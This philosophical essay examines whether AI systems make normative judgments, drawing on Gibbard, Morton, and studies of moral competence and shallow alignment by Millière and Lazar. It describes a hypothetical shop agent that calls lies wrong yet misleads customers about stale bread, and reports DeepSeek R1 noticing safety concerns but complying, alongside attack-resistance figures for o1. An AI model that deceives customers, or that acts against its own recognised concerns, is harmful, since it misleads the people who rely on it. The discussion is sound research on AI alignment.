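The agent tells the baker, "You ought to close on Mondays." She thinks she ought to stay open. If a friend had said this, they would disagree in plan, since he plans to close if he is the baker and she plans to stay open. If the agent has no plan for being the baker, she isn't disagreeing with it, any more than she would be with a fortune cookie containing the same sentence. She can still call the sentence false, which on Gibbard's theory expresses her own plan to stay open, but nobody holds the opposing view.

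The agent's lack of plans matters less than one might expect to whether she should take its advice. A barometer has no plans either, but it is still sensible to take an umbrella when it falls. If the agent's past suggestions have made money, she has a reason to close on Mondays. But if the advice is wrong, the agent does not hold a mistaken view that she could try to persuade it to change, and it cannot expect an answer from her in return.

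Expressivists and those who think normative judgments are beliefs both have to ask whether the agent is a party to the dispute. If normative judgments are beliefs, the baker disagrees with the agent only if it has a conflicting belief. But the two theories can give different answers in the same case. Suppose the baker sees no harm in a small lie about bread when the shelves are full, while the agent insists that all such lies are wrong but tells them whenever she asks it to clear the shelves. If the best interpretation is that the agent plans to be honest only when the shelves don't need clearing, then for the expressivist it agrees with the baker in plan, however long they argue. If the agent's judgment is a belief, they disagree, and the agent acts against what it believes. If two interpretations of the agent are equally good, there is no further fact about whether it and the baker disagree.

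It is also doubtful whether anyone can form the plans that this account requires. In *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, a review of Gibbard's 2012 book *Meaning and Normativity*, Morton (2014) points out that to plan on Caesar's behalf, one would need his attitudes to honor and family and all his information, including facts about hundreds of people whose names are now lost. At most, we can say that a plan made with all this in view would keep him from crossing the Rubicon. Morton argues that this leads to a dilemma. If we use "Caesar ought to hold back" to express our own limited attempt at a plan, it may be bad advice even from Caesar's point of view, but if we mean that a perfect planner in his place would choose to hold back, we are making a factual claim.

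The agent's advice to the baker faces the same dilemma, because the agent doesn't know how tired she is by Sunday night or what she owes the bank. If "you ought to close" is a claim about what a perfectly informed planner would choose in her place, the agent needs only a belief to disagree with her. Morton's own suggestion combines the two readings: a speaker endorses an idealized point of view and also has an opinion about what someone with that point of view would recommend. It is fairly easy to imagine an AI system with such an opinion, but it is as hard to tell whether the system endorses the point of view as it is to tell whether it has a plan.

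### What tests of moral competence measure

Most of the evidence about models' moral judgments concerns what they say. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts. Ten considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match a reference, which matters because reasonable people often disagree about such cases. Nearly all the papers used scenarios in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant details, and only two put models in interactive situations.

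Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral concepts and reasons from shaping one's behavior to fit them, and they think current models are far better at the first. In Gibbard's terms, a test of a system's verdicts measures whether it *avows* a norm, not whether the norm *governs* it. The baker's second agent would get full marks on such a test. That score would be good evidence of a normative judgment if such judgments are beliefs, but poor evidence if they are plans.

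Looking only at conduct has the opposite fault. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. An agent that copies the baking date without regard to the customer acts in accordance with a principle of honesty as long as the dates are right.

A February 2026 paper in *Nature* tries to avoid both faults. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May wrote it with researchers from other universities and Google DeepMind. They distinguish moral *performance*, or producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which also requires basing those outputs on morally relevant considerations.

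Their roadmap starts from the fact that models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. Testers therefore need questions that aren't in any model's training data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also repeat each scenario in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply. And they should vary details that matter morally as well as details that don't. For example, protecting a surprise party usually makes it acceptable to deceive one's spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. Since norms also differ between cultures, the authors think tests for particular cultures may be necessary.

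The baker could apply this to her 100 runs. Suppose the number of false answers falls from 20 to none when the customer mentions a weak stomach, and stays at 20 when the day of the week changes. The agent would then be responding to the harm a stale loaf might do, which would be some reason to think it weighs honesty and harm against the baker's instructions. If the number instead rose when the day was changed to Tuesday, the agent's honesty would seem to depend on incidental wording.

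These tests examine patterns of dispositions, so an interpretationist can accept them as they stand. For someone who thinks judgments are functional roles, the tests provide evidence but not proof, because a large enough lookup table could also pass if its compiler had anticipated the weak stomach case. May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might.

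### Shallow dispositions

Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the usual training, *preference fine-tuning*, cannot be expected to produce such competence. People or other models compare a model's responses to sensitive requests, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Millière considers the result shallow because the model keeps the abilities its developers wanted to suppress, and because the responses it learns for particular kinds of request carry over to similar requests but not reliably to unfamiliar ones.

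The weakness shows when two norms conflict, as when helping a user would also do harm. On Millière's account, the response depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly. A person, by contrast, can ask what she ought to do, all things considered. He borrows an example from W. D. Ross in which someone must break a promise to prevent a serious accident. She still has a duty to keep her promise, but the duty to prevent harm outweighs it.

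Millière writes that this kind of deliberation requires a system at least to reliably notice conflicts between norms, accurately assess how relevant and strong each norm is in the context, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on the result. He tested DeepSeek R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning but failed to act on it and complied with the request.

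Millière contrasts deliberation with dispositions, but a dispositionalist can accept everything he requires of deliberation. Noticing conflicts in new situations and acting on one's conclusion are also dispositions, though much richer ones than refusing a familiar request. His argument therefore supports a distinction between patterns of dispositions. It doesn't show that language models make no normative judgments, because he deliberately describes alignment in terms of behavior to avoid saying what it would take for a system to have moral values. The argument does matter for Gibbard's theory, on which making a judgment means ruling out certain plans, because a system that favors honesty under one wording and sales under another hasn't ruled out either plan.

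One objection is that people fall for the same tricks. A caller who claims to be a colleague with an urgent deadline can talk an employee into revealing a password by setting her duty to help against her duty to keep it secret. Millière answers that such tricks work mainly when stress or haste prevents people from deliberating, and that training makes people more resistant. This is a fair answer, but it implies that someone can have the capacity to deliberate and still be fooled, so a count of successful attacks can't show that a model lacks that capacity. R1's behavior is better evidence, because R1 did reason and its reasoning made no difference.

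Another objection is that developers could alter a model's internal structure so that it resists attacks without deliberating. Millière replies that attackers can get around these defenses too, and that the altered models refuse many more harmless requests. He is more hopeful about OpenAI's method of training its model o1 to reason about written safety policies before answering. But o1 still failed to resist 28 percent of attacks in a test that used the most effective techniques. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and his diagnosis may fit later ones less well.

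Lazar's more recent results suggest that models have become good at part of what Millière requires. He and his colleagues asked models to identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 written cases, then buried the cases in irrelevant detail or surrounded them with a chat transcript. The models still picked out much the same features. Lazar thinks they now do this better than people, including philosophers, at least with written cases. He distinguishes this *analytical* competence from the *practical* competence of being disposed to act on one's reasons.

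He is less confident about coherence. In another experiment, his group wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, with each version giving more reason to choose it than the one before. A statement about rescuing people, for example, might run from one person to a thousand. The models chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half of the trials. A model with coherent preferences should choose each version at least as often as the one before it. A model without the later stages of training scored 10 percent on this measure, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 percent.

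The models were more coherent about statements that resembled their alignment training. Lazar suspects that the character a model gets from training doesn't extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, but he hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, then Lazar, the most optimistic of these authors, has found something close to what Millière described. The choices were also hypothetical, so they don't show whether a model with coherent preferences would act on them.

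### Taking its words as ours

All four cells of the table depend on the assumption that the agent means *wrong* when it writes "wrong". In *Meaning and Normativity*, Gibbard argues that claims about meaning are themselves normative, and so express plans. As Morton explains the account, an interpreter considers a wide range of situations in which someone might have this or that evidence. She asks in which of them she plans to assert the other speaker's sentence if she is that speaker, and in which she plans, speaking for herself, to accept a sentence of her own. If the two sets of situations match, she takes the sentences to mean the same.

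The baker considers a message that led a customer to believe something false about a loaf. On this evidence, she plans to accept her own sentence "that was wrong". If she also plans to assert the agent's sentence "that was wrong" for the case of being the agent with the same evidence, and her plans match in enough other cases, she interprets the agent's "wrong" to mean what hers does. She can keep this interpretation even though the agent sometimes calls a misleading message acceptable. Kripke's clerk can mean addition and still forget to carry. Similarly, the baker can hold that, given what the agent means by "wrong", it ought to have condemned the message.

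On this view, someone who says "the agent judges that misleading customers is wrong" makes two claims. The first is that the agent accepts a certain sentence. The second is that the sentence means that misleading customers is wrong, and this second claim partly expresses a decision about how to treat the agent's words. Two engineers could agree about every output and every internal state and still disagree about the second claim, which would be a disagreement in plan. Their decision wouldn't be arbitrary, though. If the agent applied "wrong" only to messages longer than 200 characters, it would be foolish to plan to treat the word as a moral term.

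This account still leaves open whether the agent *accepts* a sentence or merely produces it. It also requires the interpreter to plan for the case of being the agent with certain evidence, which presupposes that there is such a case. People can try to imagine being Caesar, but nobody knows how to begin planning for the case of being a thermostat. And if the baker's verdict about the agent's words is a plan, the conditional argument applies to her as well, so whether she has reached a verdict is also a matter of interpretation. That regress is harmless in practice, since she can decide how to treat the agent's words without first interpreting herself.

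Morton doubts that Gibbard can make the decision ours. Gibbard's account relies on reasoners who draw every consequence correctly, and people don't. A quirk of the human brain might, for example, lead everyone to the same wrong sum for certain enormous numbers. If the right interpretation is the one we endorse after careful reflection, then that sum is correct. If it is the one that follows from what the speaker was committed to, our plans don't settle which interpretation is right. Morton finds both answers in Gibbard. On the first, we partly decide what the agent means by "wrong". On the second, what it means is a fact that we may be unable to discover.

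Morton also thinks that sometimes nothing settles what a word means. When people who have a word for birds first see an airplane, there may be no fact about whether the word applies to it. Similarly, if another company's software placed an order and the baker's agent told it that an old loaf was fresh, this might or might not count as misleading a customer. The way she and the agent have used those words need not settle the question. Morton suggests describing particular features of how someone uses a word without insisting on a single verdict about its meaning. The baker can say that her agent gives good reasons when it calls something "wrong" and usually answers honestly, but that this judgment has little influence on what it does when there is old bread to sell. She can tell from this description which instruction to change.
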